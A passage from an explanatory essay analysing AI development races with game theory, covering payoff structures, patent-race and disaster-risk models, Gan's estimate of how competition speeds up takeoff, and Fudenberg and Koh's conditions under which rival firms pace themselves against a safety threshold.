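Which game developers are playing depends heavily on how b relates to a. If each Fast developer causes a catastrophe independently with chance a, then 1 − b = (1 − a)². The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when a is below 0.375 and a stag hunt when a is between 0.375 and 0.6. Above 0.6, Careful is dominant. The game is never chicken under this assumption, because chicken requires two Fast developers to be far more dangerous together than two independent risks would be, as might happen if a Careful developer could contain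 its rival's accident.

At the other extreme, the technology may be so dangerous that one Fast developer is as likely to cause a catastrophe as two, so b = a. If a rival is Fast, the factor 1 − a then reduces both of a developer's possible payoffs by the same proportion, and the payoff from being Fast is two and a half times the payoff from being Careful, however high the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence. Because everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, its size doesn't affect a player's decision unless liability makes the player pay for it privately.

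*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to AI systems that build better AI systems. Each player gains 1 by starting such a process, and the process does expected damage r to each player. If the damage from two processes adds up, r = 3/4 gives a prisoner's dilemma, while at r = 3/2 neither player would start a process, whatever the other did. If a second process adds no damage, r = 3/2 gives a stag hunt.

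Conitzer compares this stag hunt to a duplex that may be extremely flammable, whose two tenants both like candles. A tenant whose neighbour lights candles gains no safety by giving them up, so both may go on lighting them, although neither would if they lived there alone. Conitzer's best explanation for why they reach this equilibrium is habit. The tenants used to light tiny candles that did no harm, and they still expect each other to light candles now that only large ones are on sale.

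At r = 1/4, both of Conitzer's players do better if both start than if neither does. The two-developer example can't produce this result because its prize is worth the same whenever it arrives. Suppose the prize is worth 150 if either developer is Fast, because useful products arrive earlier. With risks of 0.1 and 0.2, T becomes 108, P becomes 60 and S becomes 27, while R stays at 50. Game theorists call the ranking T > P > R > S deadlock. The developers then have no coordination problem, since both prefer racing together to slowing down together.

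### What favours cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors (four payoffs and trust) that all appear in one inequality. If p is the chance that the rival cooperates, a developer should cooperate when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. Customers who pay more for safe products raise R and S, and liability for accidents lowers T and P.

Trust usually encourages cooperation but discourages it in chicken, as Askell and colleagues note. In the chicken row of the table, a developer should be Fast if it thinks its rival is more than 27% likely to be Careful, so a reassuring inspection of the rival could start the race it was meant to prevent. An analyst who can't tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt can look for a change that solves the prisoner's dilemma. The paper points out that any such change also solves the stag hunt, while only some solutions to the stag hunt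 work in both.

The factors also show which assumptions to check. For example, the runner-up may still earn something, since the AI market may support several frontier developers. If the winner gets 55 and the runner-up 45, risks of 0.1 and 0.2 no longer produce a prisoner's dilemma. T falls to 47.7 and S rises to 42.3, so Careful is dominant.

The example also treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe gave each developer a payoff of −300, the same risks would give T = 42, P = −20 and S = −12, and Careful would again be dominant. How bad a developer thinks a catastrophe would be for itself can therefore matter as much as how likely it thinks one is.

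More competitors make racing more tempting. In the example, a Fast developer is four times as likely to win as a Careful one, so it would win half the time against four Careful rivals. With a = 0.4, a developer facing those four rivals would get 30 by being Fast and 20 by being Careful. With only one Careful rival, it would get 48 by being Fast and 50 by being Careful. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a related effect in a fuller model. Once a market has enough firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

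A developer that is behind has more reason to take risks than the leader. Suppose the leader wins 80% of the time at equal speeds, but the laggard can raise its own chance from 20% to 50% by being the only one to play Fast. Even if that brings a 20% chance of catastrophe, the laggard's payoff rises from 20 to 40. The leader already has a payoff of 80 and can't gain by being the only one to play Fast at the same risk, because even certain victory would then be worth only 80. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), in which the players are states, finds conditions in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, and calls this outcome subversion.

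### When developers disagree about the risk

Frontier developers disagree about the risk, and views may differ even within a company. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Meta's chief scientist signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter on the day that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described rival labs' discourse as "overwhelmingly filled with doom". In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks.

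Suppose developer A believes the risks are 0.1 and 0.2, while B believes they are 0.4 and 0.6. This is the mixed case described earlier, in which A's prisoner's dilemma preferences lead both to race. A penalty above 22 on A alone would stop the race, provided B knew about it, because B prefers to be Careful when its rival is Careful.

If B instead believed the risks were 0.4 and 0.8, it would stay Careful while A raced, for a payoff of 12 instead of 10. B considers A's racing equally dangerous in both cases, but its estimate of how much its own speed would add to the danger changes. A company can therefore believe that the race is very risky and still join it without contradicting itself, if it thinks that staying out would barely reduce the risk.

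Persuading A that B is right about the risks would help, but might not be enough. If both accepted 0.4 and 0.6, they would be in a stag hunt, where both choosing Fast is still an equilibrium. Each would need to be more than 80% sure that the other would slow down before doing so itself. Evidence might bring beliefs closer together, since *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of public debates, found that disputes about existential risk were mainly about forecasts and causes, and much less about values.

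Cooperation is harder when each developer thinks it is the safest. An essay in Time describes the common worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one will take the lead. Suppose each Fast developer really has an independent 0.4 chance of causing a catastrophe. If both know this, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 48, 50, 18 and 12, which make the game a stag hunt. Now suppose each believes that its own chance is only 0.1 and its rival's is 0.4. Each then expects 72 from being the only Fast one, 27 if both are Fast and 12 from being the only Careful one, so both think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both choose Fast, and the chance of catastrophe is 64%, although each thinks it is 46%.

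Assurance doesn't help here, because each developer would race even if it were certain its rival would be Careful. An outsider that both developers trust might help by testing their safety and correcting each one's belief about itself.

### Inferring the game from what companies do

Racing is weak evidence about a company's preferences, and the company may also have misjudged the risk. In 2026 AI Impacts, a research group, compared AI developers to cities that each rush to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy agents. A city that knows the others are pulling still doesn't know whether it should want a horse.

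A company's failure to stop alone is just as hard to interpret. The Next Web quotes a former Microsoft executive's complaint about the signatories: "It is their company. They could just stop." But a company in a stag hunt wouldn't stop alone either. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, and linked such changes to the race to be first. If that explanation is right, the change suggests that Anthropic prefers racing to holding back alone, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its rivals held back too.

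Public support for a joint slowdown has the same limitation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, on a single Saturday in September, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slower development. If they meant it, this is evidence that they prefer slowing down together to racing together. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also endorse a joint slowdown, then break it if it could do so unnoticed.

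A company's attitude to inspection also helps show which game it is playing. A company in a stag hunt has good reason to let its rivals inspect it, because they will slow down only if they trust it to do the same, while one that plans to cheat wants to inspect its rivals but keep them out of its own data centres. Since an honest company may also refuse in order to protect trade secrets, the best test is to offer inspections that keep those secrets safe and see which companies still refuse.

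### An experiment with paid participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit per round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

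The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

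The test used for the two developers also works here. The payoffs in this table assume that each player makes the same choice in every round and that the race lasts nine rounds, the expected length. The last column gives the actual share of Unsafe choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
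| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

The researchers registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. The first was that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but there was no difference. This is surprising because, given the table's payoffs, a player should need to be 68% sure that their rival will play Safe before choosing it themselves at the 60% level, but only 3% sure at the 90% level. The second was that a player's appetite for risk, which the researchers measured by asking each person to choose one of six gambles, would predict Unsafe choices.

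Part of the explanation may be that players had more than two strategies. Someone who played Unsafe just once in a nine-round race against an always-Safe rival would win by half a step. Even at the 90% level, the chance of a setback would be only 10%, and the expected payoff would be about 99 instead of 59. The same problem can arise when an analysis of a slowdown lets companies choose only between pausing and racing. The game may then look like a stag hunt even though each company would gain by cheating a little.

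Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often. But the three groups played at different times and had different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. When the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

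Most clearly, players responded to their rivals. In one of the statistical models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe. This fits a stag hunt, but it also fits ordinary retaliation in a repeated game.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers stopped controlling for the player's choice in the first round (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers also hadn't registered this analysis in advance, so it is best to treat the effect as a hypothesis to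 test in another experiment. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same race.

Experiments like this can show whether people respond to incentives as a model assumes. If players ignore a large change in risk even when they are told the exact risk, an analyst shouldn't assume that companies will respond precisely to risks they can only guess at. But the effect sizes don't apply to companies, which have months to decide, specialist staff, several rivals and billions of dollars at stake.

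The experiment also left out two things that matter for AI policy. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to weigh a catastrophe that would also harm the rival or the public. And because every participant faced a rival, we can't tell from the results how much more safely the same people would have played alone.

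## Estimating how much competition speeds up development

An analyst can estimate how much ending a rivalry would delay development by comparing the speed that developers choose separately with the speed they would choose together. Economists have made this comparison since the 1970s for companies racing to win a patent.

### Why rivals overspend in a patent race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each invest a sum at the start. A firm that invests more has a higher chance of making the discovery each year. The first to succeed takes the whole prize.

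Suppose two firms want a prize worth $18 billion, and both discount future money at 10% a year. A firm that invests $1 billion succeeds at a rate of 10% a year, and the rate is proportional to the square root of the investment. To maximise their joint profit, each should invest $1 billion. The discovery would then take five years on average, and each firm would have an expected profit of $5 billion.

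But at that point, one more dollar of investment brings the firm that spends it $2. The two firms together gain only $1, because the other dollar comes out of the rival's expected winnings. So both firms keep investing until each has spent $2.1 billion. The discovery then takes about 3.4 years, and each firm's expected profit falls to $4.6 billion.

If each of n firms succeeds at rate h and discounts at rate r, an extra dollar is worth 1 + (n − 1)h/r times as much to the firm that spends it as to the group. With no rivals, the factor is 1. It is larger when firms are patient, because they gain little as a group from an earlier discovery, but each still wants to be the one that makes it.

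Loury also found that when more firms compete, each invests less but the discovery comes sooner. In the example, a third firm would lower each firm's investment to about $1.8 billion and the average wait to 2.5 years.

Competition can make firms develop technology faster than is good for them without making development too fast for the public. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found only that competition in research can push innovation past the social optimum. Gilbert's review of the evidence on competition and research reports that society earns a higher return on research than the firms that pay for it, which suggests that ordinary research may be too slow even with rivalry. Overinvestment is also less certain when the losers can profit by imitating the winner, as AI developers often can. The case for slowing AI therefore depends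 on its dangers, which patent race models leave out.

### Adding the risk of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes the risk of disaster in its model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by lowering its safety level.

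A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety. Below full safety, doubling either the enmity e or the number of teams n halves the safety level.

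If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, the runner-up does no better by overtaking than by letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader therefore sets its safety level at 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay ahead.

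In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
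| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. The last two columns apply to frontier developers because they constantly test their own models. Neither of these two cases is always safer than the other.

Having more teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5. Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

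Armstrong and colleagues assume that the developer with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also let luck affect the outcome. Rivals then compete less if they discover they are far apart, and cut more corners if they discover they are close. Public information is riskier than private information only when a small lead is nearly certain to decide the race. Before recommending that developers publish their capability scores, an analyst should therefore ask how likely a small lead is to decide the race.

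### Putting a value on a month of delay

The models discussed so far give no dates, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of competition in months. The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

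A hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Gan's equation for the monthly hazard λ is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period, Ḟ is the speed at which it rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of using models of that capability, and k(F) × Ḟ is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. In the calibration (the numbers Gan chose for the model), a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level by 64%.

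A slower developer reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but spends longer exposed to the danger there. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan calls the reduction in H from one more month of delay the value of a month. At racing speed, this value is about 0.083. If all three developers took a month longer, H would fall from 1.39 to about 1.30 and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

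A developer that delays alone lowers H by a third as much, about 2.75%. This makes its own future profits 2.75% more likely to survive, but it has three reasons to hurry anyway.

- **Discounting.** Profits that arrive a month later are worth 0.25% less.
- **The contest.** Suppose each developer keeps a business worth 1 if there is no catastrophe, and the winner gets a further 3. With equal chances, each expects 2. A month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it 0.05, or 2.5% of what it expects.
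- **Hazard borne by others.** The delay also protects the other two developers' businesses, but the developer that delays gains nothing from this.

The losses of 0.25% and 2.5% add up to 2.75%, so the developer has no reason to slow down further. Under a common rule, which sets one limit on development speed for every developer, nobody's chance of winning changes. Each developer still loses 0.25% from a month's delay, but now saves 8.3%. The best rule for the three developers slows development until another month's delay would save each of them only 0.25%.

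N developers with discount rate r race up to the speed at which the value of a month equals Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value and κ measures how much a lead helps. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

| Case | Value of a month where developers stop slowing | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
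|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the harm to the others | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Research continues even at a 0.06% share because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By month 69 it has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than each developer's entire supply at the start. Research speed also rises only with the square root of the computing power spent on it. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% therefore adds only about four months.

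### How much of the gap the contest explains

Competition in the ordinary sense means the contest to be first. It doesn't include a developer's disregard for harm to others, which would exist even if the developer gained nothing from being first. Gan separates the effects of the two by removing one at a time, and the estimate of how much competition speeds up development depends on which is removed first.

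If speed no longer affects the prize, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%. A common rule would lower it by 69 percentage points, so the contest appears to explain 63 of those points, or 91% of the gap. If developers first take into account the harm they do to one another, the probability falls to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers it to 5.8%, and this drop is only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%.

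This is because the two forces multiply. The 8.25% at which racing developers stop slowing is 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%), where the factor of 3 comes from ignoring the harm to the other two and the 2.5% comes from the contest. Removing only the contest would lower the figure to 0.75%, and removing only the factor of 3 would lower it to 2.75%. A policy that took away the reward for being first would therefore lower the figure by 7.5 percentage points on its own, but by only 2.5 points if a law already made developers pay for harm to their rivals.

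When the probability of catastrophe in the race is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, an average of 44%.

### What slows the race in Gan's model

If one developer alone cuts research to 0.06%, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve. The rivals' reaction depends on the size of the prize. When developers start level and one slows slightly, the other two also slow if the prize is more than three times the business each keeps without winning, and speed up if it is less. In Gan's model the prize is exactly three times as large, so they don't react to a slight slowdown.

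A compulsory safety share does more, but developers undo part of the benefit. When Gan makes every developer spend 25% of its computing power on safety, all three put the remaining 75% into research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a speed rule that applies to all of them lowers it to 4.1%. Developers also offset part of the gain when safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement in productivity would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if they kept the same speed, but they race faster in response, and it falls only to 66%. The White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, would therefore leave the incentive to hurry in place.

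Full publication works as well as a common rule in this model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so hurrying wouldn't improve any developer's chance of winning. Each developer's research would also advance all three, bringing everyone's profits forward and raising everyone's risk. Each would then choose the speed that suits the group. Publishing only capability scores, by contrast, lets rivals see how far apart they are but doesn't close the gap.

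In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. A developer that delays publication by a few months has a lead for those months, and any research kept private gives developers a reason to hurry again. Foreign developers could also use the findings, a possibility Gan leaves out. Releasing an open-weight model falls short too, because its developer can keep the training methods secret.

### Whether more rivals make the race worse

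With two developers instead of three, the takeoff period in Gan's model lengthens to 27.7 months and the risk falls to 53%. With four, developers put all the computing power they can into research, finish in 14.6 months and face an 81% risk. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, developers may devote a smaller share of their computing power to research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

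Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume that the industry's total resources are fixed and that each firm divides its share between speed and safety. In their model, more of the total goes to speed when there are more firms. The model is suited to analysing a proposed merger or break-up, and Gan's to analysing the entry of a new firm with its own chips.

They also found that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, explains in its summary that with few firms, extra resources can leave more room for safety. Restricting chips could therefore increase the risk of doom when there are few firms.

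Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a different conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), that two can be the worst number of rivals. In the model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless developer's choice. A cautious developer therefore gains no safety by holding back alone, and all end up equally reckless. As more rivals join, each developer gains less from being slightly more reckless, because doing so is less likely to change who wins.

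This result depends on the size of the prize. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that a third rival reduces recklessness if the gain from winning over losing is smaller than the gain from losing over suffering a catastrophe. If the gain from winning is larger, a third rival increases recklessness. In Gan's calibration, winning adds 3 and surviving as a loser is worth 1, so Polborn's condition also implies that a third developer increases recklessness. An analyst who expects developers to fear a catastrophe much more than defeat has less reason to worry about extra rivals.

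### Testing Gan's estimate

Gan's 18 months is an assumption taken, like the 75% risk and the three companies, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also assumed that racing developers use half their computing power for research, then set κ, the value of a lead, so that they would choose to do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to cause an 18-month race, but it can't show that competition does cause one.

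The value of a lead here depends on how dangerous development is assumed to be, when it should depend on the market. If Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25%, κ has to fall to about 0.01 to produce the same race. A one-year lead then improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 12%, compared with 150% before, although nothing about customers or products has changed. An independent estimate could start from how much business AI developers have gained by releasing a model some months before their rivals released a comparable one.

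The 69 months also depends heavily on the assumed risk. The last row of this table extends Gan's equations to a risk of 5%.

| Risk if half of computing power goes to research | Takeoff period in a race | Takeoff period under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 months | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 25% | 18 months | about 48 months | 3.8% |
| 5% | about 15 months | about 22 months | about 4% |

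If the risk is 5%, the common rule delays development by about seven months, and developers would race just as fast even if being first brought them no benefit. Gan reports that below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because discounting and disregard for others already make developers go faster than that. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. The surveys weren't about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than average, but their estimates are low enough that the low-risk case deserves attention.

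The calibration also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is spread over fewer months, so hurrying avoids more exposure and delay is worth less. This gap is serious because Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the takeoff period. If κ is held at its original value, developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put as much as they can into research.

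Delay is valuable in the model mainly because safety research reduces the risk. The AI Futures Project guessed that risk assessments and government limits could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, which is a different policy. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them.

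The common rule also leaves out effects on customers and the wider public, because it maximises only the developers' joint payoff. A later takeoff postpones new medicines and cheaper services, while a catastrophe would harm billions of people who own no part of an AI company, so the public might want a looser or tighter limit. Leaving out revenue from customers also exaggerates some of the responses. When Gan's developers spend 25% on safety and 75% on research, they serve no customers, which few real companies could afford for long.

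Even the speed developers prefer depends on how patient they are. Gan's discount rate is 3% a year. At 9%, a common rule would set a 55-month takeoff with a 12% risk.

Finally, Gan requires each developer to keep the same research share throughout. Three quarters of the danger in the 18-month race comes in its last three months, so a developer would do better to slow down near the end. The AI Futures Project makes the same objection to fixed limits on research computing, which add most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. A rule that tightened as models improved could probably achieve the same safety with less delay.

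### Whether competition can reward safety

None of these models lets a developer win customers by being safer. If customers care about safety, competition could make developers more careful, because customers can leave a careless company for a rival.

Suppose releasing a model a month early earns a developer $1 billion but adds five percentage points to the chance of a failure that customers would notice. If rivals sell good alternatives, the failure might cost the developer $30 billion in lost business. The expected loss is then $1.5 billion, so the developer waits. A monopolist might lose only $5 billion, because most of its customers would have to stay. Its expected loss is $0.25 billion, so it releases early.

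Reputation can prevent failures only if customers can see them and know who caused them. Customers may notice a leak of their own data, but they can't judge how well a developer controls a model that it uses only internally. The developer and its rivals must also still be in business afterwards. A catastrophe that ruined everyone would bring the careful company no new customers. UChicago Harris similarly points out that doom is bad for business but hurts every firm, whoever caused it. Reputation is therefore more likely to prevent ordinary failures than catastrophes, except where the same precautions prevent both.

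The evidence is indirect. Customers on the OpenRouter marketplace moved quickly to cheap new models in 2025, so they could presumably abandon an unsafe developer just as quickly. But they can check price and quality much more easily than safety. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a setback worked much like a damaged reputation. Raising an already high risk of a setback didn't make players more careful, though they had no customers to lose. A better test would track how much business a developer loses to its rivals after a publicised safety failure, allowing for price changes and new models released at about the same time.

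## Judging whether rivals would slow down without an agreement

The risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every AI developer gives each a selfish reason to slow down, even if none has promised to. In Gan's model, where each developer chooses its speed once and keeps to it, one developer's restraint achieves only 27% of what a common rule would. But real developers can watch their rivals and respond, so one that slows down may lead the others to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when this would happen.

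### A race against a safety threshold

At every moment, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A year at full speed adds 1 to a firm's capability. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both face a hazard λ of a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits. This hazard stays the same or grows as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold. Because the hazard depends on the best model's capability, firms that stop above the threshold remain in danger until safety catches up.

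Until a catastrophe happens, a firm with capability A earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where B is its rival's capability and α is larger than β. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. A firm that races raises its own annual profit growth by 30 percentage points and lowers its rival's by 20. If both race, each firm's profits grow at 10% a year, so firms gain from progress as well as from being ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on its position:

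- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead chooses the best moment to stop and let its rival catch up, which may be now, later or never.
- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then follow it at speed g. If they are already above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above that they prefer to race.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

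Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, g is 0.5, and the hazard λ is the same at every point above the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at 5% a year without danger. If both race, their profits grow at 10% a year, but they may lose everything at any moment, which lowers the value of future profits exactly as adding λ to the discount rate would. Since racing adds five percentage points of growth, pacing is at least as good when λ is 0.05 a year or more.

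In general, with a discount rate of r and a current profit of 1, the two futures are worth

- both pace: P = 1/(r − g(α − β))
- both race: R = 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

P is at least as large as R when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The discount rate cancels out.

Below this cutoff, no threat can sustain pacing, because either firm can race and get at least R whatever the other does. Above it, the firms can sustain pacing with a simple threat that both will race forever if either one races. A firm that breaks away gets R from then on, which is less than P.

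A second cutoff determines whether a firm that is ahead would slow down even if its rival never did. By keeping to the threshold, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth, here 15 percentage points, and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If the hazard is above 0.15, the leader does better by slowing down. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival would then have the most capable model.

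The table uses a discount rate of 20% and gives values as multiples of current yearly profit.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.7 | 7.7 | Racing only |
| 10% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 6.7 | 3.3 | Pacing only |

When safety advances faster, pacing sacrifices less growth, so both cutoffs fall, to 2% and 6% at g = 0.8. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. Greater patience then makes pacing more attractive, because the worst hazards come late in the race.

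The cutoffs are much higher for firms that are growing fast. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, α − β would be about 0.69, and with g = 0.5 the lower cutoff would be 0.35. The firms would then hold back only if they thought racing carried at least a 29% chance of catastrophe within a year. Growth like that can't last, so the true figure is probably lower, but firms in a booming industry would still hold back only at a much higher perceived risk than the 5% example suggests. The public might want pacing even at a hazard of 1%.

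### Why the middle region depends on expectations

When the hazard is between 5% and 15%, it is an equilibrium for both firms to pace and also for both to race, but both do better if they pace. This makes the game a stag hunt played over time.

Suppose the hazard is 10% and the leader reaches the threshold half a year of full-speed development ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the rival takes a year to catch up. Racing from the start is worth 5.0 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 6.1 if the rival also paces once it catches up, and 4.8 if the rival keeps racing and the leader then races too. The leader should slow down if it sees more than a 17% chance that the rival will pace. A leader a year and a half ahead would need to be 67% sure, because it would have to hold back for three years before finding out whether the rival will pace.

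Armstrong and colleagues found that a larger lead makes the leader more cautious, but in their model the race ends when somebody wins. Here a lead keeps earning money for as long as it lasts, so giving up a large lead costs more than giving up a small one.

A firm that wrongly trusts its rival to slow down can lose little when its lead is small. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, where the hazard rises with distance, a slightly more capable firm that slows down while its rival is determined to race loses only about 1.5% of its expected profits.

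A rival that races while it is behind may still be willing to pace, because the pacing strategy involves catching up first. Its behaviour becomes informative once it draws level. An analyst who treats every rival racing from behind as proof that restraint won't work will miss some cases in which the leader could safely slow down.

Waiting also makes restraint harder. With a 10% hazard, two firms that are level with each other and above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If safety needs longer, they keep racing, even though both would have preferred to pace if they had started at the threshold.

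The best outcome for the firms may not be safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the hazard is in the middle region and r + λ is less than α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold and both do better than they would by pacing. A hazard of 6% satisfies this condition in the example. Each firm would hold back half the time, but the public would still be exposed to the danger.

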